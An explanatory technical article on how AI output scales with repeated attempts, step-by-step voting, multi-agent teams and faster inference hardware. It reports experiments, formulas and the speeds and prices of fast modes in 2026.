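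The experiments by Rance and colleagues were the least favourable to long sequences. Each method had 60 attempts per problem. In two methods, the model repeatedly revised a single answer. In a third, it wrote five rounds of twelve answers, basing each new answer on three from the round before. The strongest model did not consistently solve more problems with these methods than with 60 independent attempts.

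The reason seems to be that runs got stuck, as the previous section described. Getting stuck does no harm if the run is on the right answer. But in 15.4% of cases where two runs on the same problem both got stuck, one was stuck among only wrong answers and the other was not. Rance and colleagues estimate that escaping such traps would raise accuracy by at least 5.8 percentage points.

### Why the comparisons disagree

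| Experiment | Budget counted in | Selection | Result with a single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues (running total) | Tokens | Vote | Chain of thought far ahead |
| Sharma and Chopra (mathematics, science) | Attempts of up to 4,096 tokens | Vote | Sequence nearly always ahead |
| Chen and colleagues (images) | Images | Scoring model for the independent images, last image for the sequence | Sequence ahead |
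| Gloeckle and colleagues (verified programs) | Calls to the model | Proof checker | Several medium-length attempts best |
| Rance and colleagues (mathematics, games) | Attempts | None, since any correct answer counted | No consistent winner |

Whether more copies can replace a longer chain of thought depends on what a single attempt can do. A copy that must answer the running-total task immediately is almost never right, so no number of such copies can replace a chain of thought. In the experiments by Rance and colleagues, each attempt could already contain a full chain of thought, so a longer sequence only let the model reconsider its answer, which helps less than the initial reasoning.

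Reconsidering an answer helps more when the copy has received new information since its first attempt, such as an error message from a proof checker that points to a specific fault. Rance and colleagues deliberately left out this kind of feedback, so their models had to reassess their answers without any outside information.

The method of choosing among attempts also affects the results. Sharma and Chopra's parallel version used a vote, which ignores rare successes, and it might have scored higher if any correct attempt had counted.

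None of these budgets measures elapsed time. If a copy writes 100 tokens per second, an attempt of 4,096 tokens takes 41 seconds. Six copies working independently can finish six attempts in that time, while one copy making six attempts in a row takes just over four minutes. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend sequential attempts for the best results and independent attempts for quick ones. A copy that ran six times as fast could complete the sequence in 41 seconds.

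### When longer reasoning stops helping

A model normally stops when it has an answer, so a faster copy may just stop earlier. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, forced several models to continue by adding the word "Wait" whenever they were about to finish. Their accuracy on the 2024 AIME hardly changed:

| Model | First answer | After one "Wait" | After two |
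|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% |
| r1-distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% |

After the first "Wait", the models repeated their previous answer in 70% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. When they changed it, they could correct a wrong answer or replace a right one. Asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, one model chose 9.11, switched to 9.8, then went back to 9.11. It is hard to tell when such a model should stop without somebody who knows the right answer.

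Wu contrasts these models with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned through reinforcement learning to reason for longer and became more accurate as it did so. A copy's training therefore partly determines how much time it can use well, and running the copy faster does not change that training.

Sharma and Chopra's sequences also reached a limit. Going from six attempts to nine raised the score in 6 of 15 combinations, lowered it in 6 and left it unchanged in 3.

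### Voting on each step

Copies can do far more against compounding errors if they vote on each step before any of them goes on to the next. Suppose each copy makes a mistake on 1% of steps, independently of the others, and three copies do every step. The majority fails only if at least two copies are wrong, which has a probability of

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$$

The vote thus cuts the error rate from 1% to about 0.03%, which raises the task length with an even chance of success from 69 steps to about 2,300. That is 34 times as long for three times the work. A thousand copies that each did the whole task separately extended the length only about tenfold.

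Voting doesn't correct errors that the copies share. If all copies make the same mistake on one step in a thousand, the longest chain they have an even chance of completing correctly stays below about 700 steps, however many of them vote.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used step-by-step voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2<sup>D</sup> − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575.

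Reasoning models of the time usually succeeded with up to five or six disks when they wrote out the whole solution themselves, and almost always failed with more. At an error rate of one in a thousand moves, the chance of solving 20 disks without a mistake would be about 10<sup>−456</sup>.

The system, called MAKER, repeats the following procedure for every move:

1. Several copies of a model receive the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. Each writes down the next move and the position that results from it.
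2. The system discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format.
3. It counts identical answers and keeps requesting more until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
4. It passes the winning position to the copies that work on the next move.

In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. The right answer then wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^k}$$

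where q is again the chance that one copy gets the step right. Applied to the 1,048,575 moves, this gives:

| Error rate of one copy | Required lead k | Error rate of the vote | Chance of solving the puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0% |
| 1% | 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 1% | 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. A trillion-step task would need less than twice the lead that a million-step task needs.

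Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, and a lead of three votes. The system solved the puzzle without error. Three votes were enough for the great majority of moves, though one move took 18 rounds. A stronger reasoning model would have cost more in total even if it had made no mistakes, because each of its million answers would have cost more.

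The copies must vote on every move to keep the cost down. If each copy made 1,000 moves before each vote, with a 1% chance of error per move, its vote would be correct only if all 1,000 moves were correct. The whole job would then cost about 23,000 times as much to reach the same lead in votes.

The votes on a move can take place simultaneously, so extra copies can make each move more reliable without slowing the run. The moves must still happen one after another, so finishing sooner requires a faster model. If each move took two seconds, the puzzle would take 24 days, and a model ten times as fast would finish it in two and a half.

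### Conditions for voting on steps

MAKER requires the steps to be known in advance. Meyerson and colleagues put a complete strategy into every prompt, although it was the one models most often suggested when given none. They also concede that a short computer program could solve the puzzle. They were testing whether models can carry out instructions reliably, which they distinguish from the insight needed to produce those instructions. Handoffs are also much simpler in this puzzle than in most human teamwork, because the next copies need only the position of the disks.

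Voting works only if the right answer is the model's most common answer at every step, so its mistakes must not be concentrated on a few steps.

Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running the model twice on 10,000 random positions, and it was never wrong both times on the same position. In the full run, however, a few positions had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason. Discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format helped. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, and wrongly formatted answers often came from similarly confused reasoning. When the system instead kept long answers and tried to repair their format, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would explain.

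*LEAD* (2026) reports that voting on single steps fails in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two groups of pieces have to change places by sliding and jumping. Most steps are easy, but on a few hard ones the model keeps making the same mistake, so the wrong answer wins however many copies vote. *LEAD* got OpenAI's o4-mini past some of the hard steps by combining predictions across several steps. This gave a different view of the problem, which added information that repeating the same question could not.

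Some evidence comes from outside puzzles. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) tested a model on computing an MD5 checksum, a short code derived from a file's contents, in a transcript of 196 steps. A single wrong bit would make the checksum incorrect. Voting on each operation made the model's arithmetic with large numbers reliable. Like the puzzles, though, this task has an exact procedure to follow.

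Meyerson and colleagues have begun to apply voting to planning too. In a more general version of MAKER, some copies propose ways to split a task into two simpler ones, and others vote on the proposals. Early results on multiplying large numbers were promising. It is much less clear whether this can work for research or business strategy, because two good plans may have little in common, and the present system counts only identical answers as agreement. Meyerson and colleagues also leave open whether some important problems can't feasibly be broken into such small steps.

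## Experiments with teams of agents that divide the work

Copies in a team divide the work, whereas copies that vote on a step all do the same work. One copy, the coordinator, splits the task into parts and gives each part to a subagent. Each subagent is a separate copy that works in its own context, usually with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The coordinator or a program then combines the results. One success among a thousand independent attempts can be enough, but a team usually needs every part to be right and the parts to fit together.

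### What a team gains and what it costs

Suppose a coordinator splits the work of adding a new currency to a billing program among four subagents. The four can work at the same time and so finish sooner. Each has a short context instead of one that contains every file, and each can have instructions and tools that suit its part. A subagent that checks another's part also starts fresh, without having read the reasoning behind it.

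However, the coordinator has to write instructions and read reports, which takes tokens and time. Its instructions may leave out something important, such as the customer's remark that old invoices must keep their original amounts. Two subagents may write the same conversion function, or one may rename a field that another still uses. Coordination overhead is the time, tokens and information that a team loses in these ways.

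The system that Gloeckle and colleagues built for program proofs includes a way to handle conflicting changes. Subagents prove separate subgoals at the same time, and a subagent that judges its subgoal unprovable requests a change to the program. After the change, the system reuses finished proofs that still apply, and Lean checks the combined proof. Even so, of the four models tested both with and without dividing the work, three scored lower when they divided it, including Claude Opus 4.5 (see the previous section).

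### Teams and single agents with equal computation

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements:

| Arrangement | How it works |
|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything |
| Independent | Agents work alone, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them |
| Centralised | A coordinator assigns work and checks the results over several rounds |
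| Decentralised | Agents debate with one another until they agree |
| Hybrid | A coordinator assigns work, and agents can also message one another |

The experiments covered six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. All arrangements had the same instructions, tools and total computation, which averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

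| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Change with a centralised team | Change with an independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench (terminal tasks) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
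| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The changes are relative, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. Decentralised teams did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). The average change over all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%.

Kim and colleagues read the records of individual runs to explain the two extremes. In PlanCraft, a single agent makes a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory (which every agent could already see) and a third do the crafting. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages used up tokens that the agents needed for planning. In the financial tasks, one agent could study news and regulation, another company filings, and a third could assess the effect on operations.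 None of them had to wait for the others, and together they covered more than a single agent did in its limited number of turns.

### Saturation near 45%

Teams tended to help less where a single agent already did well. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents usually lowered the score when a single agent's success rate was above about 45%. This rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. A plausible reason is that there are fewer failures left to fix, while coordinating the agents takes just as much work.

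The exact figure deserves little weight because it is the ratio of two estimated coefficients, and one of them, the average effect of adding agents, is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Office tasks are an exception to the rule, because decentralised teams raised the success rate from 62.9% to 66.4%. PlanCraft fits the rule, but its strictly sequential tasks would explain the losses just as well.

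With only six benchmarks, it is also hard to separate the effect of saturation from other differences between the benchmarks. After Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis to account for similarities among results from the same benchmark, they no longer treated the interaction between the number of agents and single-agent success as confirmed. The coefficient for single-agent success itself held up, but it means only that tasks that are easier for one agent are also easier for teams.

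### Errors and the quality of the prediction

Kim and colleagues also estimated how far mistakes spread through a team. They used each run's token record to estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, which they call error amplification. It was set at 1 for a single agent, and was 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones, where the coordinator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer.

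Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Independent teams, for instance, failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, so the 17-fold error amplification does not mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often. Error amplification did not help predict success once the analysis included the other measures.

The full statistical model explained 37.3% of the variation in success among combinations that it had not been fitted to (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A simpler version that used only the AI model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0%, so the coordination measures added very little. This is less surprising given that each arrangement had a single value for each measure on all six benchmarks, so the measures provided little more information than the arrangement's name. The statistical model was better at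 ranking arrangements, and picked the best one for 87% of held-out combinations, compared with 20% for a random choice. These combinations all came from the same six benchmarks, and the model's predictions of success rates on a new benchmark were much less reliable.

As teams grew, they used a larger share of their turns to coordinate. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a decentralised team of three took 26.1, and the fitted curve predicts about 157 for a team of ten. With a fixed total budget, this leaves each agent little for its own work. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. A later section covers teams of thousands, which have far larger budgets.

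### Who checks the whole

A team may not check its work unless a member is assigned to do so, even though checking is supposed to be one of the advantages of a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams of Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. In each team, a manager divided the program among eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the teams' programs caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. With two weaker models, the difference was 5 points or less.

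Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. The model that classified the behaviours had information about how each run had ended, which could have biased its classifications, although it had to quote evidence for them. The behaviours explained the difference less well in a second task, a news recommender.

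Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Making one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to edit any part of it, worked better. With this change, the share of sepsis cases caught rose by an average of 26 percentage points across the models, slightly more than the 24-point gap between single agents and ordinary teams. The most reliable remedy combined this role with a written safety specification from the manager.

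### The argument that summaries can only lose information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a general argument for the single agent. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that a single agent has in its context, and M the messages that a team's agents write from C. Then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

where I(Y;C) measures how much C reveals about Y. This is the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. The reason is simple. Anyone who has the full context could write the same messages and then do whatever their recipient would have done with them. The best possible reader of C therefore makes no more mistakes than the best possible reader of M.

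The argument assumes an ideal reader, but a real model may overlook a clause on page 300 of a contract that it would have noticed in a two-page summary. The argument also assumes that M contains nothing from outside C, which is false if five subagents read five different websites and report what they find. A single agent could get the same information by reading all five sites, but it would take longer.

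Tran and Kiela tested the argument on multi-hop questions, which require several facts in a row, such as the birthplace of the director of a certain film. They gave four models between 100 and 10,000 reasoning tokens per question, to be used by one agent or shared by a team. Averaged over the models and two benchmarks, the results were:

| Token limit | Single agent | Agents working in sequence | Agents debating |
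|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With a limit of 100 tokens, neither single agents nor teams could reason usefully. At higher limits, the single agent did better on average, though debate nearly matched it at the highest limit and, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, often beat it on the harder benchmark. Both could use fewer tokens than the limit allowed, and the single agents used fewer than the teams.

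With Gemini 2.5 Flash, there were 124 questions that only the single agent got right and 72 that only the agents in sequence did. In 23 of the 124 cases, the right answer appeared somewhere in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer, which is the kind of loss the argument predicts. The single agent made the same kind of mistake in 9 of the 72 cases, but more often it had not explored enough.

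Tran and Kiela accept that a team can outperform a single agent when the single agent uses its context badly. To test this, they replaced some of the tokens in Qwen3-30B's context with random ones. The single agent still did better with 30% of the tokens replaced, but agents working in sequence did clearly better with 70% replaced. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single agent's lead without reversing it.

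### A proof that teams win

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, contrast this with a theorem by Tang and co-authors (from a different paper than *Ring-Zero*). In that theorem, a task has d steps, its depth. Each step has a width w, which acts like a number of parts that must all go right. If each part goes right with probability u, a whole step succeeds with probability σ = u<sup>w</sup>, and a single agent completes the task with probability σ<sup>d</sup>. In the team, N agents answer every step independently, and a selector picks a correct answer with probability r if there is one. The team's chance of success is

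$$\left[r\left(1-(1-\sigma)^N\right)\right]^d$$

Suppose a step succeeds 90% of the time, the team has three agents, and the selector is right 98% of the time. On a task of ten steps, a single agent succeeds 35% of the time and the team 81%, about 2 times as often. On a task of fifty steps, the rates are 0.5% and 35%, so the team succeeds about 67 times as often. This ratio grows without limit as tasks get deeper. It also grows with width, because wider steps fail more often, but only up to a limit.

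Anchan and Sen point out that nobody in this team divides the work. All N agents answer every step, as in the step-by-step voting of the previous section, and the theorem assumes that their errors are independent and that their extra tokens are free. So the two results do not contradict each other:

| Assumption | Tran and Kiela's argument | Tang and co-authors' theorem | Anchan and Sen's handoff model |
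|---|---|---|---|
| A longer context makes an agent less accurate | No | No | Yes |
| Passing work on can lose information | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both sides have the same budget | Yes | No | Yes, for each step |

### When handing over starts to pay

Anchan and Sen's own model compares two losses of accuracy. The attention tax is the accuracy an agent loses because its context grows, and the handoff tax is the accuracy lost when a new agent starts from a summary. Both are measured as −ln(probability of success), so losses on successive steps can be added.

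In their example, which uses illustrative numbers, an agent checks a financial ledger, one transaction per step. Each transaction adds k = 400 tokens to the context, and a summary for a new agent takes s = 300 tokens. Every extra token in the context adds λ = 0.000005 to the loss on a step, and every handoff adds h = 0.02, which lowers the chance of success by about 2%.

Suppose a new agent takes over after every transaction. At step t, a single agent would have k(t − 1) − s more tokens in its context than the new agent does. Averaged over all steps after the first in a ledger of L transactions, the difference is kL/2 − s. Handing over pays when the loss that these tokens cause is larger than the handoff tax:

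$$\lambda\left(\frac{kL}{2}-s\right) > h \quad\text{or}\quad L > \frac{2(h+\lambda s)}{\lambda k}$$

Here the right-hand side is 21.5, so a single agent is better for ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and a chain of new agents is better for longer ones. For long ledgers, the chain does better still if its agents hand over less often, after about √(2h/(λk)) ≈ 4.5 transactions. If a longer context did no harm, λ would be zero and handing over would never help, which is Tran and Kiela's conclusion.

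Anchan and Sen then tested the model with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Some transactions in their ledgers cancelled or completed earlier ones, so an agent had to know what had happened several steps earlier. They first measured both taxes in separate runs. The single agent's error rate per step rose from 2.7% with fewer than 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with more than 36,000. Based on these measurements, the model predicted that handing the work to another agent every five transactions would start to help at a length of 10, with a plausible range of 6 to 27.

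| Transactions | Single agent's final balance correct | Chain's final balance correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The chain won at every length tested, as predicted, and on a related measure of success the predictions were within 9 percentage points. But every ledger had at least 20 transactions, so the experiment did not show that a single agent wins on short ones. The handoff tax was too small to distinguish from zero. Anchan and Sen also settled the details of their analysis only after all the runs were complete.

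How quickly accuracy falls depends on the task. In an earlier test, Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before arithmetic problems, and the same model's accuracy at arithmetic barely fell. However, it failed to write its answer in the required form 25.5% of the time, compared with never without the extra text.

A good division of the work can help stronger models too. Anchan and Sen cite an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues that includes a task about investors' transactions in long price tables. An expert's division of the task raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, while automatically designed teams gained at most 6.6 points. The expert's division raised the score of GPT-4o, a weaker model, only from 22.1 to 22.6, since shorter contexts do not help much if a model also fails with those.

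In the ledger experiment, the agents worked one after another, so the team saved no time by working in parallel. One copy could have done the same by clearing its context every five transactions and continuing from its own note, so a single fast copy can get the same benefit from a fresh context.

### When tokens are plentiful and time is short

Equal-token tests show which arrangement makes the best use of its tokens, but like the budgets in the previous section, they leave out elapsed time. They can therefore understate the value of a team whose agents write at the same time when a company has a deadline and tokens to spare.

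Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, studied elapsed time separately from total work. In their theory, w agents each hold part of a long input and send one another single tokens. As with processors, dividing the work cannot reduce its total by more than a constant factor. Whether it reduces the number of steps that must happen in order depends on the task:

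| Task | Steps in order | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one entry in a long list | A fixed number | A fixed number |
| Tracking a state through N updates | About N/w + log w | Grows with w |
| Answering a question with k hops | About k | Grows with k |

A thousand agents could thus track a state through a million updates in roughly a thousand steps, if each combined its own thousand updates and the agents then merged their results in pairs. In the search task, each agent looks through its own part of the list, and only the one that finds the entry has to report it. More agents can therefore search a longer list in the same time.

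Multi-hop questions are the worst case for a team. To find where the boss of Anna's brother was born, the agents must identify the brother before they can look for his boss. They take as many steps as one agent would and also exchange messages at every hop. Tran and Kiela's benchmarks consist of such questions, so their results are weak evidence about tasks that divide well, such as the financial analysis in Kim and colleagues' study. Kim and colleagues suggest designs that use more computation to finish sooner, but leave them to future work.

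Suppose a single agent needs 10,000 tokens to write a report, which takes 100 seconds at 100 tokens per second. A team working at the same speed uses 1,000 tokens to plan the report, has five subagents write 4,000 tokens each at the same time, and uses another 1,000 tokens to join the parts. The team would finish in 60 seconds but use 22,000 tokens. A single agent writing about 167 tokens per second would also finish in 60 seconds, with 10,000 tokens and no handoffs.

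## Measurements of how fast one copy can run

Companies already sell speeds like the 167 tokens per second in that example. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 68.2 tokens per second at standard speed and about 170 in a faster mode, as Edwards reported in *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (2026). Much larger increases in speed are harder to buy. Fast modes like this one now often cost twice as much per token. At that price, the single agent's 10,000 fast tokens would cost as much as 20,000 ordinary ones, a little less than the team's 22,000.

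### Reading the weights for every token

Latency is how long a copy waits for its next token. Throughput is how many tokens the hardware produces per second for all copies together. The chips read a prompt quickly because they process all its tokens at once. Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that writing is slower because the chips have to fetch the weights from memory again for every new token, which takes much longer than the arithmetic. Nvidia researchers Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Efficient LLM Inference* that a chip serving very few copies uses at most about 1% of its arithmetic capacity.

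Large models run on many chips, which each hold part of every layer and must exchange partial results before the next layer can start. Leaving out smaller effects, the least time per token is

$$\frac{\text{bytes of weights read}}{\text{total memory bandwidth}} + \text{layers} \times \text{exchanges per layer} \times \text{delay per exchange}$$

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token. At one byte per weight, each pass reads 49 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips can read 576 terabytes per second, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*, so reading the weights takes 0.085 milliseconds. The chips also have to exchange data. If there are 60 layers with three exchanges each, and each exchange takes 1.5 microseconds, the delay that Davies and colleagues use for large groups of chips, the exchanges add 0.27 milliseconds.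 One copy could then write about 2,800 tokens per second. If each exchange took 6.8 microseconds, it could write only about 760.

*DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* lists the model's speed in August 2026 as 78.1 tokens per second. Software overhead explains some of the gap, but providers probably also widen it by sharing the hardware among many users.

### Why more chips stop helping

Splitting a model over more chips shortens the reading but lengthens the exchanges. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, derives a formula in which the delay of each exchange grows roughly with the square root of the number of chips. For Llama 3 70B, an older model with 70 billion weights, on Nvidia's H100 chips it gives:

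| Chips | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.9 ms | 0.3 ms | 47 |
| 8 | 5.2 ms | 1.2 ms | 156 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | about 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

A company with 104 of these chips could run four copies at about 235 tokens per second each, but one copy spread over all of them would run at only about 160. The formula probably overstates this decline, because engineers would connect so many chips differently. Davies and colleagues assume that the delay stays the same from 16 chips to 128. Even so, they calculate that going from 8 chips to 128 makes one copy of the larger Llama 3 405B only nine times as fast (86 to 776 tokens per second).

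Better models also tend to be slower. Erdil estimates that the minimum time per token grows with about the square root of a model's size, if every token uses all the weights. Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights fit this well, taking 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Adding layers slows a model more than adding width, because layers must run one after another.

### Batching

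Once the chips have fetched a weight, they can use it for many copies before fetching the next. Providers therefore process requests in batches, and each pass produces one token for every copy. jianyuh (2026), in *token economics*, describes a rack that completes a pass every 20 milliseconds, producing 2,000 to 3,000 tokens each time. Each copy gets 50 tokens per second, and the rack produces 100,000 to 150,000 per second in total.

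Adding a copy to the batch takes hardly any extra time until the batch reaches a certain size. *Inference Arithmetic* puts that size at about 295 tokens per pass for one set-up, after which arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. With long contexts, the limit comes at a smaller batch size, because the chips must also store and read a separate record of earlier tokens for each copy.

The figures of Davies and colleagues for Llama 3 405B on 128 chips show how much speed costs in numbers:

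| Use of the 128 chips | Tokens per second per copy | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 copy, context of 4,000 tokens | 776 | 776 |
| About 12,000 copies, 4,000 tokens each | 28 | 337,000 |
| 1 copy, context of 128,000 tokens | 743 | 743 |
| About 380 copies, 128,000 tokens each | 42 | 16,000 |

With short contexts, giving one copy all the hardware makes it 28 times as fast but reduces the total output more than 400-fold. These are predictions and not measurements. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) recommends scepticism about the absolute numbers, partly because the study gives its chip half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B200. (The study models a single die, and a B200 contains two.)

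### Making the same model faster

Smaller batches are the simplest way to speed up a copy. Speculative decoding, where the large model checks a small model's draft in one pass, uses the arithmetic capacity that small batches leave idle. The decoder keeps the draft up to the first rejected token and then adds one token from the large model. If the draft has k tokens and each has an independent chance a of acceptance, one pass yields on average

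$$\frac{1-a^{k+1}}{1-a}$$

tokens. With four drafted tokens and an 80% chance of acceptance, that is 3.4 tokens per pass. If drafting adds a fifth to the time of a pass, the copy runs 2.8 times as fast. At a 50% chance of acceptance, it runs only 1.6 times as fast. The gain is therefore largest on predictable text, such as routine code, and smallest where the large model has an idea that the small one would not have had.

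The acceptance rule leaves the large model's probabilities unchanged. Suppose the small model proposes looking up the customer's order 80% of the time, and the large model would do so 64% of the time. The decoder accepts this proposal with probability 0.64/0.80, or 80%, and otherwise draws from the options to which the small model assigned a lower probability than the large model did. The agent therefore looks up the order 0.80 × 0.80 = 64% of the time, the same as with the large model alone.

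Different hardware can also make a single copy run faster. Cerebras, a chip maker, uses an entire silicon wafer as one chip and puts the memory beside the processing cores. Cerebras (2026) gives the wafer's memory bandwidth as 21,000 terabytes per second, about 36 times that of the Nvidia rack above. But one wafer holds only 44 gigabytes, so a large model has to be split across several wafers, each holding different layers. Ma and Patterson note that Cerebras and its competitor Groq both had to add external memory as models became too large for the memory on their chips.

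OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol writes up to 750 tokens per second on this hardware, up to 14 times its standard speed. Cerebras states that the weights, precision and reasoning settings are the same as in the standard version. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion weights, at 981 tokens per second on Cerebras, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026). That was 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest cloud provider, which used ordinary AI chips, and 23 times the median.

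The start-up Taalas builds a single model's weights into the chip. *Inference Blindness*, by mtrajan, reports that the chip runs a Llama model of 8 billion weights at 17,000 tokens per second, compared with about 230 on an Nvidia H200. The chip can't run a different model, which is no drawback if the model stays fixed. Nobody has yet shown that this approach works with a leading model, which would need far more silicon.

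Switching to a smaller model also increases speed, but it changes the quality of every step. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, writes more than 1,000 tokens per second. Its speed is weak evidence of how fast OpenAI's best models can run.

### Speeds and prices in late 2026

Anthropic offers Claude models at up to 2.5 times their standard speed, with the same quality, according to the *Fast mode* guide for its coding tool. Anthropic does not explain how, though smaller batches would have this effect. OpenAI sells a similar Fast mode and a quicker Ultrafast mode, with prices listed in its *Flagship models*. Ultrafast can run without special hardware, and Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports up to 8 times the standard speed on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* lists the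 median speed of OpenAI's Fast mode on live traffic through Vercel's servers.

| Model and mode | Speed | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, fast | up to 2.5 times standard | $40 (twice standard) |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast | up to 2.5 times standard | $80 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Fast | median of 84 tokens per second | $100 (twice standard) |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | up to 8 times standard | $300 (6 times standard) |

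At full speed, a copy of GPT-6 Astra in Ultrafast mode writes tokens 8 times as fast as a standard copy, at 6 times the price per token, so it costs as much per hour as 48 standard copies. Those 48 copies would together write 6 times as many tokens as the Ultrafast copy. Ultrafast is worth the money only if the work has to happen in sequence or someone is waiting for it.

Claude's fast mode cost six times the standard price in February 2026 and twice the standard price from May, according to *Fast mode*, a third-party guide from claudefa.st. OpenAI charges three times the standard price for GPT-6.2 Astra in Ultrafast mode until the end of February 2027, and six times after that. It also gives a 40% discount on background requests that can wait up to eight hours.

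### Comparing models with people

A fast typist writes about one word per second, and most adults read about four. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word. At 68 tokens per second, a model writes about 50 times as fast as the typist and 13 times as fast as most adults read. At 750 tokens per second, it writes more than 500 times as fast as the typist.

These ratios do not measure how fast a model thinks, because people do much of their thinking without putting it into words, and a model may need thousands of tokens for something a person sees at a glance. Such counts can also mislead in chess. According to a comment on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, chess programs on home computers in 1997 needed far more time than the best players to play as well, even though they examined many more positions per second than any human.

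Comparing hardware does not settle whether models think faster than people either. A chip's clock ticks about a billion times per second, while neurons fire at most a few hundred times. But according to the same post, even a small matrix multiplication takes 4.5 microseconds on Nvidia's A100 chip, which is over 6,000 ticks, and a model has to do hundreds of these in a row for each token. The post also estimates that the brain has enough computing power to run the language models of the time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second, and concludes that those models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. However, this estimate compares total computation and does not measure how many dependent steps a brain or a model can complete in a second.

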